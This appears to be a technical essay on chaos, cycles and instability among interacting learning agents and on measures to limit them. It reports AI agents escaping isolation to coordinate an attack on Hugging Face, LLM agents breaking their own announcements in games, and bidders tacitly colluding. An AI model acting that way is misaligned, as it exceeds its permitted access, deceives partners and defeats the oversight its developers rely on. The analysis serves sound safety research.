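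Instead, the agents in all 72 runs gathered close together. They chose position 0 whenever γ was greater than 12g, and a position at or near 12 when the ordinary reward was clearly larger. When the two were similar, the same settings could lead to either outcome, depending on the random seed. Agents that read the payoffs and pick the best position would be expected to switch suddenly like this, so the switch doesn't require complicated dynamics. The dependence on the seed is more informative, because even someone who knows the model and all the payoffs may be unable to predict which position the group will choose.

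Different models can also treat the same message differently. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds, with 20 trials of each set-up. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action and then chose what to do.

In one game, diners split a restaurant bill equally, which gives each an incentive to order the expensive meal. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents ordered expensive meals throughout, so they stayed at the Nash equilibrium and earned its payoff of 2. Groups of Llama-4-Maverick agents announced expensive meals but nearly always ordered cheap ones, which kept them away from the equilibrium and earned them 2.99. Both groups broke their announcements more than 96% of the time.

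When Shi and colleagues mixed different models, some agents treated announcements as commitments and others ignored them. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round, before the agents had seen any results, so learning dynamics can't have caused them. The gaps lasted for all ten rounds, but ten rounds are too few to show whether the agents would eventually adapt or start to cycle.

### Replacing one version with another

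When users or capital move towards more successful models, the replicator equation can describe how the models' shares change, even if no model learns. Qian tested one such case in a betting market where three agents observed the same random bit, one exactly and two through noisy sensors. Each round multiplied an agent's wealth by its bet on the true outcome divided by the market's average bet, which is the multiplicative weights update applied to agents instead of actions.

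In theory, the logarithm of the best-informed agent's wealth should grow by 0.325 more per round than that of the next best agent. Over 40 rounds, the ratio of their wealth would grow by a factor of about 440,000. In all five runs, the best-informed agent ended with at least 99.9% of the wealth.

The equation can't describe the release of a new model, because a strategy that starts with zero share stays at zero. A release moves the system to a new starting point, possibly in another basin of attraction. Cross-play between the new version and its future partners is a more useful check, as it was for the pricing agents that stopped charging high prices when researchers changed their partners.

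In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) simulated ten generations of twelve agents that could give resources to one another. The recipient of each gift got twice what the donor gave up. After each generation, the more successful half survived, and new agents replaced the rest, devising their strategies after seeing the survivors'. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative over the generations, while groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o agents made little or no progress. These models are now old, so the experiment is better evidence about the process than about current systems.

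Runs of the same model also differed, which Vallinder and Hughes took as a sign of sensitive dependence on initial conditions. Random sampling could produce the same variation, so the experiment doesn't show whether small initial differences grew. The agents inherited strategies from survivors of the same game, whereas a company may change a model for reasons unrelated to how it interacts with other agents.

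### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 had joined the attack.

The incident is strong evidence that a large group of agents can behave in ways its developers did not foresee. An analysis that treated the agents as isolated would have left out the messages they used to coordinate. As in the hide-and-seek experiment, calculating the equilibrium more accurately would not have helped if the calculation used a model of the wrong game.

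These findings don't show cycles or chaos in learning. That would require a record of policies over time or a comparison of closely matched runs, whereas METR described a single episode. The number of agents involved isn't enough to identify the cause. Many copies of a model might respond in the same way to a shared message, or participation might spread from one agent to another. Either process could produce a large coordinated group without chaotic dynamics or any change to the agents' weights.

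### Has anyone measured chaos among frontier agents?

Nobody appears to have done so. The closest study of agents exchanging ordinary text is *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026). Committees of five agents debated policy questions for 20 rounds and reported how strongly they preferred each of three options. Shimao and colleagues first used a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, in a set-up where identical runs gave identical results. Rewording the question without changing its meaning still made the committees' preferences diverge and often changed their final decision. Agents that judged the question once and independently were often less sensitive to the wording, so discussion seems to amplify the differences.

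Shimao and colleagues also tested commercial models by repeating identical runs at temperature 0, and estimated a growth rate from the logarithm of the distance between runs. On one health-policy question, with no assigned roles, the rate was 0.022 per round for committees of GPT-4.1-mini agents and 0.095 for committees that mixed different models. These rates aren't necessarily Lyapunov exponents, because the calculation can't distinguish exponential growth from slower growth. If the distance grew in proportion to the round number, the same fit over rounds 3 to 20 would give about 0.10. Repeated runs of commercial models also contain new random disturbances in every round, so the distance between them doesn't isolate the effect of a small initial difference. Shimao and colleagues say that they have not proved chaos.

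In a follow-up, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) show how small changes enter the discussion. They disturbed the internal state of Qwen2.5-7B at single tokens. When the two highest-scoring tokens were nearly tied, 11.8% of the disturbances changed the text within the next ten tokens, compared with none when the leading token had a large advantage. They then let the committee continue from 15 of the altered texts. All 15 transcripts remained different, but preferences or the decision changed in only four, and the final decision changed in three of those. They did not compare the committee with a single agent, so the result doesn't show how much interaction contributed to the changes.

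Strict chaos may be impossible in such committees, because its definition requires arbitrarily small differences to grow, and the smallest possible change to the text is one token. Also, if each agent sees a limited amount of text and always chooses the highest-scoring token, the system has a finite number of states, so it must eventually repeat one and then cycle. That could take longer than any actual run, so small changes can still ruin a forecast.

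In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) makes the state continuous by feeding a weighted average of possible next tokens back into the model instead of a single token. In open-weight models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, this loop could settle into repeating text or become chaotic, depending on the temperature and on a fixed vector added to the model's internal state. When Jones connected two copies of the loop, the difference between them grew at about the rate that the theory of coupled chaotic systems predicts.

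This is direct evidence that language models can produce chaos when they receive their own continuous output as input, and that the theory extends to a connected pair. But Jones kept the prompt and input length fixed, and notes that ordinary text generation, in which the context grows, is a different system. *Chaos in reason* (2026) applies related methods to the chain-of-thought reasoning of language models, which doesn't involve interaction between agents either.

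A convincing test on frontier agents would run many pairs of groups, giving the two groups in each pair slightly different starting text but the same random numbers. Researchers would track how the differences within each pair grew over many rounds, and compare that growth with what happens when a single agent is tested the same way with the same total amount of text. Outside users of commercial models usually can't control the random numbers, so the companies that run the models are best placed to run this test.

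## Predicting and limiting what interacting agents do

Developers usually test an AI system before they release it. If the system will interact with others that adapt, there is a simple argument that the test covers less than it seems to:

1. A test examines one joint policy, which consists of the policies that the agents and their partners have at that moment.
2. The joint policy changes after release, because agents learn, adapt to one another or receive updates.
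3. Nobody can read the path of these changes off the game's equilibria.
4. The test therefore doesn't cover what the agents do later.

This shows only that evidence is missing, not that the agents will cause harm. Many tests don't even examine a joint policy. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. The report's more than 40 authors don't necessarily endorse every claim.

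Hammond and colleagues write that adaptive agents can become unstable through feedback loops, cycles, chaos, bifurcations and distributional shift, where an agent meets situations unlike those in its training because other agents have changed. They knew of no observations of chaos in frontier AI systems, and they report that most research on such dynamics concerned small, abstract games. But the argument about testing doesn't depend on chaos, because a slow drift into another basin of attraction, or the end of a long transient, would also make an old test result irrelevant.

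Equilibrium is a poor guide to the path because learners may never reach one, or may have several to choose from. An analyst may also have a slightly wrong model of the game. Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Game-to-Real Gap*, study players who each compute an equilibrium from their own model and then play their part of it. They prove that arbitrarily small differences between the models can lead to arbitrarily large errors in the costs that players predict. Suppose two players choose numbers u₁ and u₂, and each receives

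payoff = uᵢ(0.99uⱼ + εᵢ) − ½uᵢ²

where uⱼ is the other player's number, ε₁ = 1 and ε₂ = −1. In equilibrium they choose about 0.50 and −0.50, and the first player gets 0.13. If the second player believes that ε₁ is 0.98, it chooses −1.50 instead, and the first player gets −0.37. An error of 2% has turned a gain into a larger loss, because each player's choice depends almost one for one on the other's. These players plan once and never learn, so errors of this kind come on top of any instability in learning.

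### The 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. According to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by nearly 1,000 points, then recovered quickly and ended the day down 348.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission concluded that a single large sale had triggered the crash. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* summarises their account. A trader used an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, to hedge a position. The algorithm sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, and finished within 20 minutes.

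Such a rule can amplify its own sales, because the volume it follows includes trades that those sales cause. Suppose other traders would trade B contracts a minute without the algorithm, and each contract it sells adds m contracts to the volume as traders pass it on. If m is 1, the algorithm's sales settle at about 0.10B a minute, and if m is 5, at about 0.16B. If m is above about 11, its sales grow every minute without limit.

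In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, did not trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded to the selling pressure. Kirilenko and colleagues wrote in a 2014 version that these traders contributed by demanding immediate trades ahead of other participants, and reported in the 2017 version that the most active ones did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. These statements are compatible, since a fixed trading rule can do more damage in a falling market than in a calm one.

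The crash illustrates a problem with testing programs separately, since the selling algorithm's effect depended on how others traded. If the programs followed fixed rules, however, it is not an example of learning that failed to converge. According to Finextra's *Flash in the pan?*, the regulators also examined how key participants withdrew from the market, which left few buyers. Hammond and colleagues add that similar programs reacting to the same signals can all buy or sell at once, and that the danger could grow if a few frontier models make the decisions for very many agents.

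### Auctions with bidding software

Online advertising relies on software that keeps adapting after release. Advertisers often compete in second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Economists call these auctions truthful because bidding one's true value is an optimal strategy for any bidder who wants to maximise value minus payment, whatever the others bid. Hammond and colleagues use auto-bidding, in which software bids for advertisers, as an example of unstable dynamics that destroy this property.

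But the property fails even before any agent learns. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) describes software that maximises the total value of the adverts it wins, as long as the advertiser gets at least a set amount of value per dollar. After rescaling, the condition is that total payments don't exceed total value. In one example, truthful bids win items worth 8 in total for a payment of 7. Raising every bid by a sixth wins a further item, worth 7, at a price of 8. Total value and total payments both rise to 15, so the bidder wins more value than it would by bidding truthfully and still meets the target.

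Learning can also undermine truthfulness even when advertisers care about value minus payment. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) considers people who tell a no-regret learning agent what an item is worth to them and let it bid. It shows that they can gain by misreporting that value to their own agent in second-price auctions, while in first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bid, they do best to report it truthfully. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) cites a finding that no-regret bidders in second-price auctions tacitly collude to some degree, which leaves the seller with less revenue than truthful bids would.

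The bids may also never settle. In the model that Paes Leme and colleagues study, each program multiplies all its values by one number, mᵢ, and adjusts that number according to its surplus Uᵢ, which is total value minus total payments:

dmᵢ/dt = Uᵢ

A bidding program raises its bids when it has money to spare and lowers them when it has overspent. Paes Leme and colleagues proved that two bidders converge if their multipliers stay bounded and each item is a tiny part of the total. Three bidders can approach a limit cycle. When the first bids more, the second pays more and cuts its bids, which lowers the third's costs. The third then bids more, which raises the first's costs and makes it cut back. In simulations of such rings, bids cycled when the number of bidders was odd and settled into one of two patterns of alternating high and low bids when it was even.

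Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, prove that larger markets of this kind can approximate a broad class of dynamical systems as closely as desired, including Chua's circuit, a standard electronic example of chaos. They numerically estimated a positive Lyapunov exponent for the resulting auction. They chose the items and values to produce chaos, so the result doesn't show that real advertising markets are chaotic.

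### Objections

Many deployed models have frozen weights, so their policies can't drift through further training. If every agent is frozen, starts each session with no memory and meets a fixed set of partners, a joint test remains valid until somebody changes one of these conditions. But frozen agents with notes or a long conversation can still adapt through text, and a new version of any partner creates a new joint policy. The test also has to include the right partners and every channel between them, and the Hugging Face incident showed that developers can get this wrong.

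Another reply is that many of the outcomes people care about are averages, which can be predictable even when behaviour isn't. In auto-bidding, for example, each multiplier changes at a rate equal to the surplus, so the total surplus over a period is the multiplier's final value minus its initial value. If multipliers stay between 1 and 5, the average surplus after 1,000 units of time is within 0.004 of zero, even if the bids cycle or behave chaotically. Anagnostides and colleagues also cite proofs that closely related bidding rules achieve at least half the best possible welfare, measured by what advertisers could pay, whether or not they converge.

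Average behavior is reassuring only if the harm depends on the average, so it offers less protection when harm is concentrated in time. Fifteen minutes is about 0.015% of a year's trading hours, so a crash of that length could barely change an annual average. In the earlier two-road example, average traffic matched the equilibrium exactly, yet drivers were worse off than they would have been at equilibrium.

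Noise raises a different doubt about the theory. Hammond and colleagues point out that chaos is rigorously defined only for deterministic systems, while real learning involves random exploration and sampled data. Noise can blur the fine structure of a chaotic attractor and make long-run frequencies easier to estimate, but it does not make individual runs easier to forecast. In the earlier example with a Lyapunov exponent of 0.04, random disturbances of 0.01 would cut the prediction horizon from 288 updates to about 58. Beyond that horizon, a forecaster has to predict probabilities instead of a path.

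Institutions also slow change. A company may review each new model for weeks, which leaves time to repeat a joint test. But its reviews don't slow a competitor's updates, or software such as bidding programs that adjusts itself between reviews.

Some cycles are beneficial, and Hammond and colleagues say that cycles need not be risky in themselves. In the three-player version of Matching Pennies from earlier, everyone earns zero on average at the only equilibrium. Learners instead approach a cycle of six outcomes, in each of which two players win 1 and one loses 1, so the group earns a total of 1 per round. The cycle excludes the two outcomes in which all three lose. To judge whether a cycle is dangerous, an analyst therefore has to find out which outcomes it includes.

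### Preference graphs and sink equilibria

A preference graph gives a rough map of those outcomes. It has one node for every combination of the players' pure strategies. An arrow connects two nodes if they differ only in one player's strategy, and it points to the node that player prefers. A sink equilibrium is a set of nodes in which you can follow arrows from any node to any other, but no arrow leads out of the set.

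A sink equilibrium can be a single outcome or a set of outcomes that play keeps moving between. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only sink equilibrium is mutual defection. The Stag Hunt has two, one for each pure equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, all four outcomes form a single sink equilibrium, because at each outcome one of the players wants to switch. The chain recurrent set used in the impossibility theorem also describes where play can return, but it is harder to compute.

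A larger cycle appears in rock-paper-scissors when each player gets 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and −3 for a tie. Either player gains by switching away from a tie, so arrows lead from the ties to the six other outcomes. In each of those, only the loser can gain by switching, and only to the action that beats the opponent's. The six outcomes therefore form a cycle that no arrow leaves. Players who follow it never tie, although they would tie a third of the time at the game's equilibrium.

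Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, prove that any such cycle without outgoing arrows is an attractor of the replicator dynamics. Because the graph depends only on which outcomes each player prefers, the result holds despite payoff errors that don't change these preferences. Biggar and Papadimitriou also cite work showing that sink equilibria determine all the attractors in several classes of games, though not in every game.

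To draw the graph, an analyst needs a complete list of actions and every player's preferences. Ten agents with ten actions each give ten billion outcomes. If the list leaves out an action, the graph can show a sink that the agents can actually leave. A list for the hide-and-seek experiment, for example, would have left out the seekers' riding on boxes. A sink may also contain most of the outcomes, and then it rules out little. The theorems don't cover large learning steps or neural networks.

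### Testing whether a cycle is stable

Biggar and Papadimitriou also give a test for cycles that have outgoing arrows. It uses best-response dynamics, a continuous version of fictitious play. Every action's accumulated payoff grows at a constant rate until some player switches actions, so the analyst can calculate how long each outcome lasts before the accumulated payoff of some player's next action catches up with that of its current one.

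In the rock-paper-scissors example, if Tₖ is the time the players spend at the k-th outcome, these calculations give

Tₖ = 2Tₖ₋₁ + Tₖ₋₂ + Tₖ₋₃

Each stay at an outcome eventually lasts about 2.55 times as long as the one before, so a full cycle through the six outcomes takes about 273 times as long as the previous cycle. By the time the players leave an outcome, their latest stay there makes up about 61% of the whole history. Someone who watched for a limited time could easily mistake that outcome for a stable resting point.

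The general test combines all the steps of a lap into one matrix, which converts the accumulated payoffs at the start of the lap into those at the end. The cycle is stable if the matrix has one real eigenvalue (a factor by which it stretches some direction) that is larger in absolute value than all the others, and if players whose accumulated payoffs start in the corresponding direction follow the cycle, spending a positive amount of time at each outcome. For a stable cycle, that eigenvalue is always greater than 1, and in the example it is about 273.

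If the penalty for a tie is only 0.5, a losing player would rather tie, so arrows lead out of the cycle and the simple graph theorem no longer applies. The cycle still passes the matrix test for stability, and each lap takes about 3.3 times as long as the last. If there is no penalty for a tie, the game is ordinary rock-paper-scissors, this growth factor falls to 1, and the cycle fails the test.

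Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a cycle is stable under best-response dynamics exactly when it is stable under replicator dynamics, so the same test covers both. The test is fast, but the analyst has to supply the cycle. They leave open whether there is an efficient way to find a stable cycle or to decide whether a game has one. The test doesn't detect chaotic attractors, and a game in which no cycle passes the test isn't necessarily safe. It also requires exact payoffs, which developers rarely have for tasks with many moves.

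### Trapping regions

For some purposes, it is enough to prove that learners never enter a dangerous region, wherever else they go. Czechowski and Oliehoek (2023), in *Safe Multi-agent Learning via Trapping Regions*, propose a way to do this. Write the agents' joint learning rule as

x(t+1) = x(t) + ηF(x(t))

where x contains all the numbers that learning adjusts, F gives the direction of learning and η is the step size. A closed, bounded set of joint strategies is a trapping region if one update from any point in the set leads to a point strictly inside it. Learners that start in the region can then never leave, even if they cycle or become chaotic.

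When steps are small enough, it suffices to check the boundary, because learners have to cross it to escape. For a box, each adjustable number must increase on the face where it has its lowest permitted value and decrease on the face where it has its highest. Czechowski and Oliehoek show that a box with this property is a trapping region if

η < (slowest inward speed on any face) / (L × fastest speed in the box)

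where L limits how quickly F can change from one point to another. If the analyst knows L, an algorithm can prove the condition for a whole face by dividing it into smaller and smaller pieces and checking the centre of each.

The first example has two learners with losses x⁴ + εxy and y⁴ − εxy. The ε terms make the learners rotate around the equilibrium at x = y = 0, and the fourth powers act as friction. Close to the equilibrium, friction is so weak that steps of any fixed size push the learners outwards, so they never reach it. But on the side x = r of a square with half-width r, x changes at a rate of at most −4r³ + εr. This is negative if r > √ε/2, and the other sides give the same condition. The learners therefore stay inside any such square if they take small enough steps.

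The example also shows why numerical certificates need care. With r = 0.1, ε must be below 0.04. Czechowski and Oliehoek report that their algorithm succeeded at exactly 0.04, with a maximum step size of 10⁻¹⁷. At that value the learners' inward speed falls to zero at one corner of each face, so the reported success is probably due to a rounding error.

A second example uses simulated traffic lights at four junctions. Each junction divides a 60-second cycle between two directions of traffic and learns to reduce its own queues. The aim was to guarantee every direction at least 20 seconds of green, so the candidate region allowed each junction to give its first direction between 20 and 40 seconds. Czechowski and Oliehoek tested 125 points on each of the region's eight faces, and learning pointed inwards at all of them. The test took about half an hour on 32 processors, whereas simulating 500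 learning steps from a single starting point took eight hours.

They conclude that learning never leaves the region, but their check doesn't prove this. The test points were 5 seconds apart in each direction, so some points on the faces were more than 4 seconds from the nearest one. A proof would need a limit on how much the direction of learning can change over that distance, which they couldn't derive because they had no formula for the simulator. The result also applies only to the traffic they simulated.

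Not every system has a trapping region, because every update must shrink the region's volume. Plain gradient updates in Matching Pennies expand volume, so those learners can't have a trapping region away from the edges. If a fine for leaving the equilibrium adds friction, as in an earlier example, a disc around the equilibrium is a trapping region for step sizes below about 0.025. A square isn't, even at those step sizes, because rotation carries the players out through its sides. The analyst therefore has to find a region that is safe and also has a shape the updates don't carry the players out of.

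The number of test points needed grows exponentially with the number of adjustable parameters. With five test points per dimension, a system with 20 parameters would need about 760 trillion, and neural policies can have millions of weights. Czechowski and Oliehoek suggest freezing most of a network and letting only its last layer learn after release, which would make the method more practical if that layer were very small. The certificate also assumes the analyst knows every agent's learning rule and that updates contain no noise. An outside agent with a different learning rule, or an unusually large random update, could take the system out of the region.

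### Repeated simulation

If a system is too large to analyse, developers can simulate it many times with different random seeds and starting policies, and count how often something harmful happens. This works even beyond the prediction horizon because it estimates the probability of an outcome rather than forecasting a single run. If an outcome has probability p in each run, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ.

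| Probability per run | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance that 20 runs miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 12% |
| 1% | 299 | 82% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 98% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 99.8% |

Twenty runs without an incident are therefore weak evidence of safety, because they are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an incident in almost 14% of runs. If an outcome occurs in 1% of runs, there is about a 92% chance that it would not appear in any of the eight seeds used for the diagnostics on deep Q-networks. Eight seeds may be enough to describe typical behaviour, but not to rule out rare behaviour.

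Running more simulations doesn't help if they all end before a failure would appear. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma example, Q-learners cooperated for about two million rounds before cooperation collapsed. Thousands of simulations could all have missed the collapse if they stopped after one million rounds. The table's figures would also be too optimistic for runs that share a starting policy or the same model of outside events, because those runs aren't fully independent samples of what could happen after release.

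The simulator also has to include the partners, tools and communication channels that the agents will have in use. Developers can vary these between runs and deliberately search for bad cases, which often finds a rare failure faster than random sampling. But this search doesn't directly estimate the failure's probability, so it can't replace the random runs.

### Smaller and staggered updates

Developers and regulators can also restrict the system so that they have less to predict. Hammond and colleagues suggest limits on the size, frequency and timing of learning updates, and on the number of interacting agents. They present these limits as options for regulation and report no tests of them, so the evidence comes mainly from simple models.

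Smaller updates help when instability comes from overshooting. In the two-road game, a small enough step makes the equilibrium stable, and the trapping-region guarantee also requires small steps. Anagnostides and colleagues found that auctions with only two bidders and two items could become chaotic when the bidders updated in separate rounds, but only if the learning rate was large enough. But their construction based on Chua's circuit is chaotic even in the limit of infinitely small steps, so smaller updates only slow the motion down. Halving the step size roughly doubles the number of updates before the agents reach the same point, which gives people more time to notice a problem.

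Staggered updates prevent agents from all reacting to the same situation at once. Suppose half the drivers in the two-road game learn in odd rounds and the other half in even rounds. Close to the equilibrium, each round's updates then correct the error half as strongly. With b = 0.7, the threshold for instability rises from about 9.5 to 19. Halving everyone's learning rate would raise it by the same amount, so staggering has no advantage over slower learning here.

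It does have an effect of its own in Matching Pennies. If Row updates first and Column then responds to Row's new strategy, with a step size of η, the quantity

a² + b² + 4ηab

stays constant from one full round to the next. For step sizes below 0.5, the players therefore move around an ellipse instead of spiralling outwards, but they still don't converge. With more than two players, the order of updates can also decide whether learning reaches an equilibrium, as the earlier results on random games showed.

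Staggering updates makes testing harder. If ten companies each update their agents once a week, the group has one new joint policy a week when they all update together and ten when they update at different times. A test result may not hold after the next update.

Changing the rules of an interaction can sometimes remove an instability that smaller steps would only slow down. Paes Leme and colleagues simulated auctions in which the winner paid a weighted average of its own bid and the second-highest bid. In one market where bids cycled under second-price rules, they converged once the weight on the second-highest bid fell below about 0.85. Paes Leme and colleagues also proved that, with many small items, their bidding rule always converges in a pure first-price auction.

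That result depends on the programs multiplying all their values by a single number, which isn't necessarily the best way to bid in a first-price auction. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023) finds that advertisers can gain by giving the programs false targets or budgets if the programs bid optimally, but not if they use a single multiplier. An auction designer who wants both stable bids and honest advertisers would therefore have to restrict the bidding software as well as change the payment rule.

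### Automatic halts and rollback

An automatic halt stops the agents when a measurement crosses a threshold. Hammond and colleagues cite the temporary trading halt during the flash crash as a precedent. Prices recovered that day, but we can't tell from one episode how much the halt contributed, because we can't observe the same crash without it.

A halt is most likely to help when the problem depends on speed, because it gives people time to cancel a faulty order and buyers time to return to the market. It helps less when the problem is in the learning rules. For example, two gradient learners in Matching Pennies that are paused and restarted continue around the same circle.

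The threshold also needs to trigger the halt before serious harm occurs. A halt based only on reward could miss a problem like the slow build-up that ended the Q-learners' cooperation. Where harm takes only seconds, the halt has to work without waiting for human approval, and false alarms then cause problems of their own.

Rollback replaces the current policies with earlier ones, which is useful if a recent update caused the problem and the earlier joint policy was safe. But restoring one agent doesn't restore its partners. Suppose two gradient learners in Matching Pennies start with a = 0.1 and b = 0, and after a quarter of a lap reach a = 0 and b = −0.1. If only Row returns to its old policy, the pair moves to a = 0.1 and b = −0.1. Exploitability doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, and the players move around a larger circle.

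Restoring both players returns them to the original circle, and the same learning rules then take them along the same path again. To prevent a repeat, developers would have to freeze the restored policies or change how they learn. They would also need saved copies of any notes, estimates and stored experience that influence the agents, and agreement from every company whose agents take part. Some changes in the outside world, such as completed trades or leaked data, can't be reversed.
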